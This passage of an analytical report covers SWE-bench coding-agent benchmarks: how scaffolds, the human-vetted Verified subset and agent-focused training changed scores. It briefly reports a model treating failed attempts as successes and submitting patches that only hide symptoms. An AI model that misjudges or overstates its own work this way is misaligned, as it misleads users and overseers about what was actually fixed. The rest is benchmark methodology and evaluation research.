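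None of these designs could make up for a weak model. In *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver*, Ma, An and colleagues (2024) tested two small open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified. Switching from BM25 retrieval to Agentless raised one model's score from 0.8% to 1.8% but lowered the other's from 1.4% to 0.8%. Agentless helped both models only after they were trained on about 80,000 examples of finding and editing code, which are steps in its pipeline. They then scored 6.6% and 7.2% with Agentless, compared with 2.6% and 2.0% with retrieval.

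Stronger models later depended less on the scaffold. In July 2025, SWE-bench's own mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a shell, reached 65% on Verified.

### The records in August 2024

On 5 August 2024 the best scores on the leaderboards were 20% on the original SWE-bench and 43% on Lite, as OpenAI noted. The 43% belonged to Aide. The 20% was probably Amazon Q Developer, a commercial agent, which *Agentic Coding Strides Forward* lists at 19.75%. The record on the original set had moved as follows:

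| Date | System | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 with BM25 | 1.96% |
| 2 April 2024 | SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo | 12.47% |
| 9 May 2024 | Amazon Q Developer | 13.82% |
| 15 June 2024 | AppMap Navie with GPT-4o | 14.60% |
| 17 June 2024 | Factory Code Droid | 19.27% |
| By 5 August 2024 | Amazon Q Developer, later version | 19.75% |

Devin and Aider are missing from this table because they ran on only 570 tasks. Another coding assistant, Genie, soon beat the 20% score with 30.1%.

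The scores on Lite were higher mainly because its tasks are easier. Lite also attracted more competitors, since it was much cheaper to run. At SWE-agent's average cost, a full run came to about $5,600 on the original benchmark and about $750 on Lite.

Lite therefore gives the best view of how far scaffolds alone could raise a score. Both ends of the tenfold range that OpenAI found for GPT-4 come from the same November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and so do two results in between:

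| Scaffold for GPT-4 Turbo | Lite tasks resolved | Resolved rate |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 retrieval, one reply | 8 | 2.7% |
| Shell only | 33 | 11.0% |
| SWE-agent | 54 | 18.0% |
| CodeR | 85 | 28.3% |

The range mattered for OpenAI's tests of dangerous abilities. Tested with the retrieval scaffold, GPT-4 Turbo would have appeared able to fix about one in 37 Lite issues. Seven months after its release, outside researchers had gotten it to fix more than one in four without changing the model. OpenAI concluded that it should keep testing its models as scaffolds improve, including after training has ended.

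## The 500 human-checked tasks and what they did to the score

On 13 August 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team published SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 tasks. GPT-4o in the Agentless scaffold resolved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of the new set. The model and scaffold were the same, so the difference came from the choice of tasks.

OpenAI had found three problems with the original tasks, all of which lowered scores. Some tests checked details that the issue never mentioned, so they rejected correct patches. Some issues were so vague that a programmer could not tell what to change. Some projects were hard to install reliably, so tests could fail whatever the patch did. Running the tests in containers dealt with the installation problem, but the other two required people to read the tasks.

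### Three reviewers and a veto

OpenAI recruited 93 software developers who knew Python to review a random sample of 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks. Each first had to pass a test built from 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. The reviewers had time to get to know each of the 12 projects, though they were not necessarily experts in them.

A reviewer scored each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue gives enough information to solve it, and again on whether the FAIL_TO_PASS tests would reject valid solutions. A 0 or 1 meant any problem was minor, and a 2 or 3 meant the task should be removed. *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), a mobile app benchmark that adopted this kind of review, describes the four issue scores as clear, slightly ambiguous but with an obvious reading, vague, and lacking necessary information.

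The reviewers also estimated how long a developer would need to work out and write the fix, and they could report any other serious fault, such as a test that could be passed with a trick.

Three reviewers labelled every task separately, and OpenAI counted only the worst of the three labels. If two reviewers gave a task's tests a 0 and the third gave them a 2, OpenAI removed the task.

| Result of the review | Share of the sample | Approximate number of tasks |
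|---|---|---|
| Issue too vague | 38.3% | 651 |
| Tests may reject correct patches | 61.1% | 1,038 |
| Removed for any reason | 68.3% | 1,160 |
| Kept | 31.7% | 539 |

The first two rows add up to 99.4%, so at least 31.1% of the tasks had both faults. At most 7.2% had a vague issue and fair tests. This is roughly what one would expect, because when an issue leaves open how the program should behave, the tests still check for a specific behavior that a solver can only guess.

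From the roughly 539 tasks that survived, OpenAI took as many as possible that were rated as taking over an hour, then filled the remaining places at random. This left out only about 39 tasks, so favoring long tasks changed the set little. If the set includes every long task that survived, a purely random choice would have included about 42 of them instead of 45.

### A task that nobody could have solved

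One rejected task, scikit-learn 14520, concerns `TfidfVectorizer`, a tool that turns documents into numbers. A user noticed that it accepted a `copy` setting but ignored it, because a later line always used `copy=False`. The user linked to the two places in the code and ended the issue by asking whether they had missed something.

A programmer could reasonably make the setting work, remove it, or reply that the behaviour is intended. The maintainers instead decided to phase it out. Their fix prints a deprecation warning, a notice that a feature will disappear in a later version, whenever someone uses `copy`. The FAIL_TO_PASS test checks for the exact text of that warning, which begins "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22" and then says that support will end in version 0.24.

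The maintainers settled on this wording while discussing the pull request, which the AI system never sees. A patch scores zero even if it makes `copy` work as the user expected or prints a sensible warning in other words. To pass, it must reproduce the sentence, including the version numbers, which a model could hardly do unless it had memorized the fix.

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), by a team at Zhejiang University, describes a milder case from Django. The issue is a request for a deprecation warning on a template feature called `length_is`, so a solver knows what to build. But the test again requires the exact message, which isn't in the issue, and the reviewers judged the test unfair.

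### How much the veto removed

A rule that removes a task after one objection will throw out many good tasks. If each reviewer wrongly objects to one fair task in ten on a single question, the chance that at least one of three independent reviewers objects to a fair task is $1-0.9^3$, or 27%, on that question alone. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably too strict, but preferred losing good tasks to keeping bad ones.

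The company released all the labels, so others could measure how often the reviewers agreed. According to *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, all three reviewers called the issue vague in only 61 tasks, while at least one did in about 650. All three objected to the tests in 321 tasks, while at least one did in about 1,040. Requiring unanimity would have removed between 321 and 382 tasks for these two reasons, or 19% to 22% of the sample, instead of more than two thirds.

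Requiring all three developers to agree before removing a task would have been too lax, since it would keep tasks that two of them thought unfair. But the labels show that for 68% of the tasks, at least one of three developers had a serious objection. The gap between 22% and 68% is wide enough that "68% of SWE-bench is broken" is a poor summary of the review.

Similar reviews of other benchmarks removed a much smaller share of tasks. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which covers seven other programming languages, followed the same guidelines with two reviewers per task and removed about a third of its 2,456 tasks, leaving 1,632. *MobileDev-Bench* removed 24.8% of its 541 tasks. The comparison is loose because the tasks came from different projects and had gone through different automatic checks first.

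The reviewers also missed some unfair tests. The Zhejiang team rechecked the tasks whose tests all three reviewers had accepted. It discarded 148 of them, either because the tests required an exact error message that the issue did not give or because the two people checking could not agree. Some flawed tasks therefore ended up in Verified, and their number mattered once scores approached the top of the scale.

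Language models have trouble reproducing these judgements. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) used the labels to tune an automatic filter for vague issues. With one prompt, 75% of the issues a model called vague were also labelled vague by humans, but it found only 24% of all the issues with that label. With another prompt it found 40%, but only 66% of the issues it called vague had the label. Human review is slower. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* puts it at about an hour of work and $100 per task, which would be about $170,000 for a sample of this size.

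### From 16% to 33.2% with the same model

GPT-4o's two scores also show how it did on the tasks that the reviewers removed. The score on the whole benchmark is a weighted average of the scores on kept and removed tasks. If $k$ is the share of tasks kept, then

$$s_{\text{all}} = k\,s_{\text{kept}} + (1-k)\,s_{\text{removed}}$$

With 31.7% of tasks kept, a score of 33.2% on those and 16% overall,

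$$s_{\text{removed}}=\frac{16-0.317\times 33.2}{0.683}\approx 8.0$$

GPT-4o with Agentless therefore resolved about 8% of the removed tasks, a quarter of its rate on the others. Because the 16% is rounded, the true rate on the removed tasks could be anywhere from about 7.3% to 8.7%.

The calculation assumes that the 1,699 tasks represent all 2,294, which is safe for a random sample of this size. It also assumes that the 500 published tasks represent the 539 that survived, which is nearly true because so few were left out, and that the two runs differed only in their tasks. OpenAI ran each scaffold only once per set, so luck could have moved either score a little, but not enough to explain a doubling.

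Other systems from 2024 give similar results. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists the Verified scores of 107 systems on the leaderboard, including two whose scores on the original set also appear in the record:

| System | Original SWE-bench | SWE-bench Verified | Implied score on removed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 12.47% | 22.4% | 7.9% |
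| Agentless with GPT-4o | 16% | 33.2% | 8.0% |
| Amazon Q Developer, July 2024 | 19.75% | 38.8% | 10.9% |

The Amazon row lists two scores on the assumption that the same version of the agent earned both. In all three rows, the score on Verified is roughly double the score on the original set.

A direct count for SWE-agent shows the same pattern without any assumption about the sample. SWE-agent resolved 286 tasks in the original set, including 112 of the 500 in Verified (22.4%). The other 174 were among the 1,794 tasks outside Verified, a success rate of 9.7%. That is a little above the 7.9% in the table because those 1,794 include about 600 tasks that nobody reviewed, many of them presumably fair.

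A score of 8% on the removed tasks also means that many of them were solvable. If the fair tasks among them had been as easy as the kept ones, and the rest impossible, about 24% of the 1,160 removed tasks, or 280, would have been fair. The real number is probably higher, because the removed tasks were harder on average. This fits the evidence that the veto discarded many fair tasks along with the broken ones.

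### Easier tasks or fairer ones

One objection to Verified is that the reviewers simply produced an easier test, and their own time estimates lend this some support. They estimated that 196 of the 500 tasks would take less than 15 minutes and only 45 (9%) would take more than an hour, compared with 22.2% of tasks in the original sample.

The review removed a much larger share of the long tasks than of the short ones. About 377 of the 1,699 tasks were estimated to take more than an hour. If Verified contains all of those that passed the review, only 12% passed, compared with about 37% of the shorter tasks. OpenAI included as many long tasks as it could, but the vetoes had left very few.

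Data in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* suggest why. The table covers only tasks on which all three reviewers agreed, after the Zhejiang team had removed some doubtful ones:

| Verdict of all three reviewers | Tasks | Average lines in the reference patch | Average files in the reference patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue clear | 1,015 | 26.1 | 1.5 |
| Issue vague | 61 | 74.4 | 2.9 |
| Tests fair | 512 | 14.2 | 1.2 |
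| Tests unfair | 321 | 78.2 | 2.2 |

The human-written fixes for tasks with unfair tests were more than five times as long as those for tasks with fair tests. A long fix involves more decisions, such as what to name a new option or what an error message should say, and the tests may depend on any of them. Filtering for fair tests therefore favours small changes, even if nobody is trying to make the benchmark easier.

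The loss of long tasks is still too small to explain the doubling. Suppose that GPT-4o resolved none of the tasks above an hour, which would give their loss the largest possible effect, and did equally well on the shorter tasks in both sets. To score 16% on the original set, it would have needed to resolve about 20.6% of the shorter tasks, which make up 77.8% of that set. They make up 91% of Verified, so the score would have risen to 18.7%, well below the actual 33.2%. A shift toward very short tasks within the group under an hour could add something to the 18.7%.

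OpenAI tested the objection better by comparing tasks with similar time estimates. If scores were higher on Verified only because it has a larger share of easy tasks, systems would do no better on its 15-minute tasks than on those in the original set. Systems did better within each band of difficulty, averaged over all the scaffolds OpenAI tried. The effect was clearest in the two shortest bands, which have the most tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, scores within each band stayed about the same as on the original set, as one would expect from a subset chosen to be easier.

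This is good evidence that the reviewers removed many tasks that were unfair and not just long. It does not fully answer the objection, because time estimates capture only one kind of difficulty. The reviewers estimated the time as if the task had no serious faults, so a task with a vague issue could get a short estimate even though the hard part was working out what the user wanted. An experienced maintainer can often guess that, or ask. Removing such tasks makes the benchmark fairer to a system that cannot ask questions, but it also removes a test of a skill that programmers need.

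In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) likewise consider the filtering necessary but describe the result as a somewhat biased sample of real programming, with clear issues and well-defined solutions. They add that some of the rejected issues might have been solvable with more context.

The original set understated what the models of 2024 could do, but Verified leaves out much of the difficult work. GPT-4o's 33.2% on Verified is how often it could fix a small, clearly described fault, while its 16% on the original set is how often it could pass the tests of an ordinary pull request, including tests that no one could have passed from the issue alone.

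### What the 500 tasks contain

Most of the work in Verified consists of small repairs. The time estimates match the size of the human fixes fairly well, according to Brand and Denain:

| Estimated time for an experienced developer | Tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | too few for a useful average |

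The estimates may be too low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had engineers fix six of the issues. The four estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks are too few to correct the scale, and the engineers may not have known the projects, while the estimates assume a developer who knows them. Still, the labels are better for ranking tasks than for predicting how long a fix takes. OpenAI also pointed out that the estimates assume the developer finds the solution, and that a typical engineer would probably fail on some of the tasks.

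According to an Amazon analysis that Brand and Denain cite, about 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% are requests for new features and 4% are refactorings, which reorganize code without changing what it does. In the same analysis, 78% of the human fixes changed only functions, and the average fix changed 1.87 functions. A system can therefore do very well on Verified without designing anything larger than a function.

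The tasks come from the same 12 repositories as the original benchmark but are spread even more unevenly. Nearly half come from Django, up from 37% in the original set. Django, SymPy, Sphinx, matplotlib and scikit-learn together account for more than 80%, while the five smallest repositories supply about 8%. A model that is good at Django therefore has a large advantage, and a high score is weaker evidence of skill with unfamiliar code than it would be if the tasks came from 500 separate projects.

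Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and some were about 12 years old when Brand and Denain looked at them in June 2025. One Django task deals with moving a project from Python 2 to Python 3, a change that most programmers finished long ago. The fixes still work in current Python, but the code uses few of the language's newer features. Most of the issues and their fixes had also been public for years before the models were trained, so a model might reproduce a fix from its training data.

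In some tasks, the user who reported the bug also suggested a fix. One SymPy issue, estimated to take under 15 minutes to fix, includes such a suggestion, though the maintainers merged a slightly different five-line fix. Other researchers have called these hints leaked solutions. Brand and Denain disagree, because many projects ask for a suggested fix in their issue templates and a maintainer would have the same hint. The hints are realistic, but they mean that part of the benchmark tests checking and adapting someone else's idea.

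### Two series of scores

A chart that joins scores on the original set to later scores on Verified shows progress that did not happen. If Amazon Q Developer's scores on the two sets come from the same version, for example, the chart shows it gaining 19 points in the summer of 2024 without a change to the agent.

No fixed multiplier can convert scores on the original set to Verified scores. In 2024 the Verified score was about twice the original score, but that ratio cannot hold as scores rise, since a system at 60% on the original set would need 120% on Verified. The correct conversion depends on how many of the removed tasks a system can solve, which changes as models improve. A system that scores 95.5% on Verified would score about 36% on the original set if it solved only 8% of the removed tasks, as GPT-4o did, and about 95% if it solved nearly all of them. Its actual score must be somewhere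 between the two, because some of the removed tasks are sound and others require an exact sentence that no reader of the issue could guess.

Several published accounts still combine scores from the original SWE-bench and from Verified into one series. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in *Automating AI Research* (2026), uses SWE-bench as evidence that AI systems may soon build their own successors. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, he says scores rose from about 2% for Claude 2 in late 2023 to 93.9%. The 2% is from the original set and the 93.9% is from Verified. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a rise from "the low single digits to saturating the benchmark in two years", also without mentioning the change of tasks.

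Websites that collect scores make larger errors. CodeSOTA's timeline, labeled "SWE-bench Verified resolve rate over time", begins at 1.96%. Its next points are 12.5% for SWE-agent, from the original set, 13.8% for Devin, from a sample of 570 original tasks, and 19% for AutoCodeRover, from SWE-bench Lite. The chart therefore presents results from other task sets as Verified scores. It also credits Claude 2's 1.96% to SWE-agent, a scaffold that did not exist in October 2023. The *SWE-Bench Progression Timeline* divides 80.9% by 1.96% and calls the result a 41-fold improvement.

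Every Verified task is also in the original set, which gives a sound way to extend the Verified series backwards. Anyone who has a system's patches for the original set can count how many of the 500 Verified tasks it resolved. This is how SWE-agent can have a Verified score for a run from April 2024, four months before Verified existed.

It probably also explains a puzzling figure in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. The report gives the best score at the end of 2023 as 4.4%, more than double the 1.96% in the original paper, and compares it with 71.7% on Verified for OpenAI's o3 model. It says its charts show Verified scores but doesn't specify which set the 4.4% comes from. *Technical Performance*, Stanford HAI's web summary of the same chapter, doesn't specify the set for either score. But 4.4% of 500 is exactly 22 tasks, and Claude 2 resolved 45 tasks in the original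 set. If 22 of those 45 are also in Verified, the 4.4% is Claude 2's score on Verified and the comparison with o3 is fair.

Starting from 4.4% reduces the 41-fold improvement to about 18-fold, but Clark's comparison would still show a rise of 89.5 percentage points, down from about 92. Joining the two series therefore barely affects the claim that systems went from solving almost none of the tasks to nearly all of them in under three years. It distorts the timing more, because it understates how well systems did in early 2024 and then shows a leap in August. On Verified alone, the scores were probably 4.4% for Claude 2 in October 2023, 22.4% for SWE-agent in April 2024 and 38.8% for Amazon Q Developer in July.

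## From 33% to 75%: models trained to work as agents

Between August 2024 and August 2025, the best single-attempt scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 40% to about 75%. In the months before that, new scaffolds and pipelines had raised scores even when the model stayed the same. During this period, the big jumps came with new models, and many of the scaffolds were simpler than those of 2024. The likely reason is that developers had begun to train models for the work an agent does, such as opening files, running commands, reading errors and trying again.

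These are the scores that Anthropic and OpenAI reported for their own models:

| Date | Model | Score on Verified |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 49.0% |
| December 2024 | o3, as announced | 71.7% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% |
| April 2025 | o3, as released | 69.1% |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% |
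| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% |

The first two scores come from Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released before Verified, so its row gives the model's release date rather than the test date. The upgraded version solved 245 tasks, up from 167.

OpenAI announced o3 four months before releasing it. According to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models*, the announced version scored 71.7%, 22.8 points above o1, the company's previous reasoning model, which puts o1 at 48.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 62.3% was therefore a record only among models that the public could use. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April scored 69.1%. OpenAI (2025) did not explain the drop in its release post, but noted that it had built no special scaffold for the model and had left out 23 tasks that would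 not run on its systems.

The scores for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 come from Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, which lists results that Anthropic reported. Claude Opus 4, released with Sonnet 4, scored about 72.5%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives GPT-5's score and o3's score at release. GPT-5's 0.4-point lead over Claude Opus 4.1 means little, since GPT-5 also skipped those 23 tasks.

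### A shell and an edit tool

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 49% in a scaffold with only two tools, four points above the previous record. Anthropic described the scaffold in an engineering post, *Raising the bar on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024). One tool runs shell commands, and the other views, creates and edits files. The prompt suggests an approach but does not fix the order of steps. A run lasts until the model ends it or fills its 200,000-token context window. The scaffold has no planner, fault localizer or voting among patches, all of which had helped systems earlier in 2024.

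Anthropic still put a lot of work into the tools. To change a file, the model quotes the old text and gives its replacement. The edit goes through only if the old text occurs exactly once in the file. Otherwise the model gets an error message and can try again. The model sometimes gave the wrong path after moving to another folder, so Anthropic made the edit tool accept only full paths.

In a typical run, Claude looked through the repository, wrote a short script to reproduce the bug, and ran it to confirm the failure. It then edited the source code and ran the script again to check the fix. It submitted its patch after 12 steps, and the hidden tests passed.

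Some successful runs were far longer, taking hundreds of turns and more than 100,000 tokens. SWE-agent's successes with GPT-4 Turbo had typically taken about 12 steps. Anthropic's staff compared runs by the upgraded Claude with runs by older models and found that it corrected itself more often and tried different solutions instead of repeating a mistake. A model that can recover from its errors makes better use of a long run and has less need for a scaffold that keeps it on a fixed path.

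The model still failed on about half of the tasks. It often treated failed attempts as successes because it could not see the hidden tests. Some of its patches covered up a symptom where the code needed a deeper change. The scaffold also gave it no way to view image files, which made many matplotlib tasks harder.

Companies that sell coding assistants found that extra tools added little. Trae gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a shell, an editor, a searchable map of the code and a tool for step-by-step thinking. Single attempts resolved 60.6% to 62.6% of the tasks, about the same as Anthropic's own 62.3%. Bloop's *Scoring 71% on SWE-bench Verified in half the steps* describes an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 that worked best after the company removed its custom tools. Bloop kept only two tools, including the shell, which it says Anthropic had trained the model to use. These results are fairly believable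 because both companies would have liked to show that their own tools helped.

### Working notes

Most of the later models in the table are reasoning models, which write long working notes before they answer or act. In these notes, a model can compare several possible causes of a bug before it changes any code.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can work with or without such notes, a feature Anthropic calls extended thinking. Users can set a limit on the notes' length, up to 128,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* says the company trained this ability with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. For the 62.3% score, Anthropic gave the model a shell, an editor and a "thinking tool", according to a note reprinted in cnbang's *细看 Claude 3.7 两个重要的 Benchmark*. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when and how to use tools. It also used roughly ten times as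 much computing power for reinforcement learning as before.

Two open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek give a rough idea of how much reasoning adds. DeepSeek built both on the same base model, but gave R1 much more training in reasoning than the ordinary model, V3. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) reports that V3 scored 42.0% on Verified in the Agentless pipeline and R1 scored 49.2%. The seven-point gain is useful, but much smaller than the rise over the whole year.

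Models that don't write long notes also improved. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched o1 although it was not a reasoning model, and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025 without a reasoning mode, scored 54.6%. Writing more does not always raise scores. GPT-5 scored 5.8 points higher than o3 while producing 22% fewer tokens and making 45% fewer tool calls.

### One step of reinforcement learning

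Software repair suits reinforcement learning because tests can judge the result without a person. According to *SWE-RM* (2025), the developers of three open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1, used test feedback this way. The example here combines a test-based reward with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the update rule that Wei and colleagues used. The number of successes is made up.

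1. The training program picks an issue and gives it to the model, along with a copy of the repository from before the fix.
2. The model makes 16 separate attempts, each in a fresh copy. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. The program runs the required tests on each of the 16 patches. Suppose that four patches pass them all.
4. Those four attempts get a reward of 1, and the other twelve get 0.
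5. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make the four successful attempts more likely and the twelve failures less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the rest of its group. If $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. A success counts for more on a hard issue than on an easy one. If 12 of the 16 attempts had passed, each success would have had an advantage of only 0.58.

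The program then changes the parameters $\theta$ to increase

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}\right]$$

where $G$ is the number of attempts and $\rho_i$ is the probability that the adjusted model would produce attempt $i$, divided by the probability before the adjustment. For a success, raising $\rho_i$ increases $J$, but only until $\rho_i$ reaches $1+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, the model gains nothing from making the attempt more than 20% likelier in one step. This keeps a few lucky attempts from changing the model too much. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes the model for drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

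Each training step changes the model only slightly, so training takes many steps. Wei and colleagues ran 1,600 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 issues per step, or about 819,000 attempts in total.

If all 16 attempts at an issue fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that issue. A model that solves an issue 5% of the time has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, but a model that solves it 1% of the time has only a 15% chance. Reinforcement learning therefore works much better when training starts with a model that already has some skill.

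A faulty test that rejects correct patches, like many in the original SWE-bench, would also teach a model to avoid correct solutions. *SWE-RM* names noisy tests and sparse rewards as the main limits of this kind of training.

### SWE-Gym and the supply of tasks

Training on repositories requires thousands of tasks with working tests, and no public set existed until late 2024. The 19,000 examples that Jimenez and colleagues collected for SWE-Llama came without installed software, so a model could copy the human patches but not run any code.

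*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced 2,438 tasks that a model could run, taken from 11 Python repositories that are not in SWE-bench. Installing the projects and checking the tests took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time.

Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet work on the tasks in OpenHands, an open-source agent scaffold, and kept 491 runs whose patches passed the tests. They then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to imitate these runs step by step. In the same scaffold, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%.

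Training also reduced the share of tasks on which the model repeated the same action at least three times in a row, from 29.4% to 23.8%. For the smallest model in the experiment, with 7 billion parameters, the share fell from 39.6% to 21.0%. Scores were still rising with the number of training runs when Pan and colleagues used up their computing budget.

The model could not yet improve by learning from its own successes. Pan and colleagues added 868 of the trained model's successful runs to the 491 from the stronger models. The original model scored 8.7% on SWE-bench Lite after training on this mixture, compared with 15.3% after training without its own runs. They suspected that a better training method or a stronger starting model would fix this. A model's own successes come mostly from easy tasks, and in other experiments they got slightly better results by limiting how often a task could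 appear in the training data.

### SWE-smith and bugs made to order

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, found a much cheaper source of tasks. Instead of looking for old bugs and rebuilding the software around them, they installed the current version of a project and broke it. They did this in several ways:

- A language model added a bug to a function, or rewrote the function from its description alone and often made mistakes.
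- A script made random changes, such as deleting a loop or swapping an operator.
- A language model undid an old pull request.
- A script combined several smaller bugs.

The team kept a bug only if it made at least one test fail, and about half did. A language model could then write an issue describing it. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories, again without any from SWE-bench. It took about 20 hours of human work and cost $1,360.

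Using SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 8,686 of the tasks and succeeded in 36% of its attempts. Yang and colleagues kept 5,016 successful runs, with at most three per task, and trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model to imitate them. With one attempt per task, its score on Verified rose by 33.4 points to 40.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58.2% in the same scaffold, so the training closed about two thirds of the gap between the two models.

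The artificial tasks worked nearly as well as realistic ones in small tests. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 9.2% after training on bugs made by undoing pull requests and 8.6% after training on bugs made by a script's random changes. Issues written by a language model were as useful as real ones. However, *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that artificial bugs are enough. When it compared the two datasets using the same training method, SWE-Gym's tasks produced slightly better results than SWE-smith's, although SWE-smith has about 20 times as many.

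### SWE-RL and rewards without tests

SWE-Gym and SWE-smith both trained a weaker model to copy a stronger one, so they do not explain how the stronger model got its skill. SWE-RL, which Wei and colleagues developed mostly at Meta, used reinforcement learning without output from OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

Running tests on hundreds of thousands of attempts would have been expensive, so Wei and colleagues compared each patch with the human one. They started with about 11 million pull requests from public repositories outside SWE-bench and picked those that fixed a bug described in an issue. The model received the issue and some files and had to write the changes in a single reply. A reply in the wrong format earned −1. Any other reply earned a similarity score between 0 and 1, calculated by a standard Python function:

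$$\text{similarity}=\frac{2M}{T}$$

where $M$ is the number of matching characters and $T$ is the total length of both patches. If a patch of 100 characters and one of 140 have 90 characters in common, the reward is $180/240=0.75$.

This reward is quick to compute but less accurate than a test. A correct patch can get a low reward if it fixes the bug differently from the human patch, and a patch with one wrong character can get nearly 1 and still fail. A stricter reward, given only for an exact copy of the human patch, worked worse. It stayed near zero throughout training because models almost never produce an exact copy.

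In early experiments, the models edited every file in the prompt, as SWE-Llama had in 2023. Wei and colleagues solved this by adding related files that should stay unchanged.

They trained Meta's Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, and then tested it on Verified with the right files in the prompt:

| Version of Llama 3.3 | Replies in the correct format | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.2% | 5.4% |
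| Trained by imitation | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the rise from 5.4% to 34.8% came from learning the format. On tasks where its format was correct, the model resolved 44% before training and 36% afterwards. This drop does not show that training made its repairs worse, because the untrained model probably got the format right mainly on easier tasks. Reinforcement learning's 5.2-point lead over imitation is a better measure of what it added, because both trained versions drew on the same pull requests and nearly always used the correct format.

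The model resolved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified in the complete SWE-RL system, which picks one of 500 patches per task. The skill also carried over to some other work. The model's score rose from 60.5% to 71.6% on a test of working out what input would make a short program produce a given output.

Wei and colleagues pointed out that their model never learned from interacting with a repository, because it wrote each fix in one reply. By 2025, the leading laboratories probably combined a strong model, many steps per attempt, and rewards from tests, but none of these three projects did.

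### Training compared with other causes

The open projects are the best evidence that training can produce gains as large as those in the records. SWE-Gym kept the model's size and the scaffold the same and changed only the training. The largest gain of this kind came later, when *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a large set of real tasks and raised its score from 22.0% to 64.0%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored about the same a year earlier, but the Qwen3 model is small enough to run on a single large graphics processor.

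The laboratories' own models also improved a lot when the scaffold stayed roughly the same. In Anthropic's two-tool scaffold, Claude 3 Opus scored 22%, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33% and the upgraded version 49%. In SWE-agent, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 58.2%, though SWE-agent itself may have improved between the two runs.

At the same time, the choice of scaffold came to matter less, at least among the good ones. The scores here come from the lists by Wei and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, and from Trae:

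| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% (SWE-agent) | 38.8% (Agentless) | 15.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 46.2% (AutoCodeRover) | 53.0% (OpenHands) | 6.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.2% (SWE-agent) | 62.6% (Trae) | 4.4 |

The lists do not show which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet each scaffold used. The scores in the middle row almost certainly come from the upgraded version, since no system had passed 45% before that version came out.

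Prices suggest that larger models were not the main cause of the higher scores. A much larger model would normally be slower and more expensive to run, but the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same price and speed as the original. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also cost the same as its predecessors, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*. OpenAI's small models improved faster than its large ones. Their score rose from 23.6% for GPT-4.1 mini in April 2025 to 71.0% for GPT-5 mini in August.

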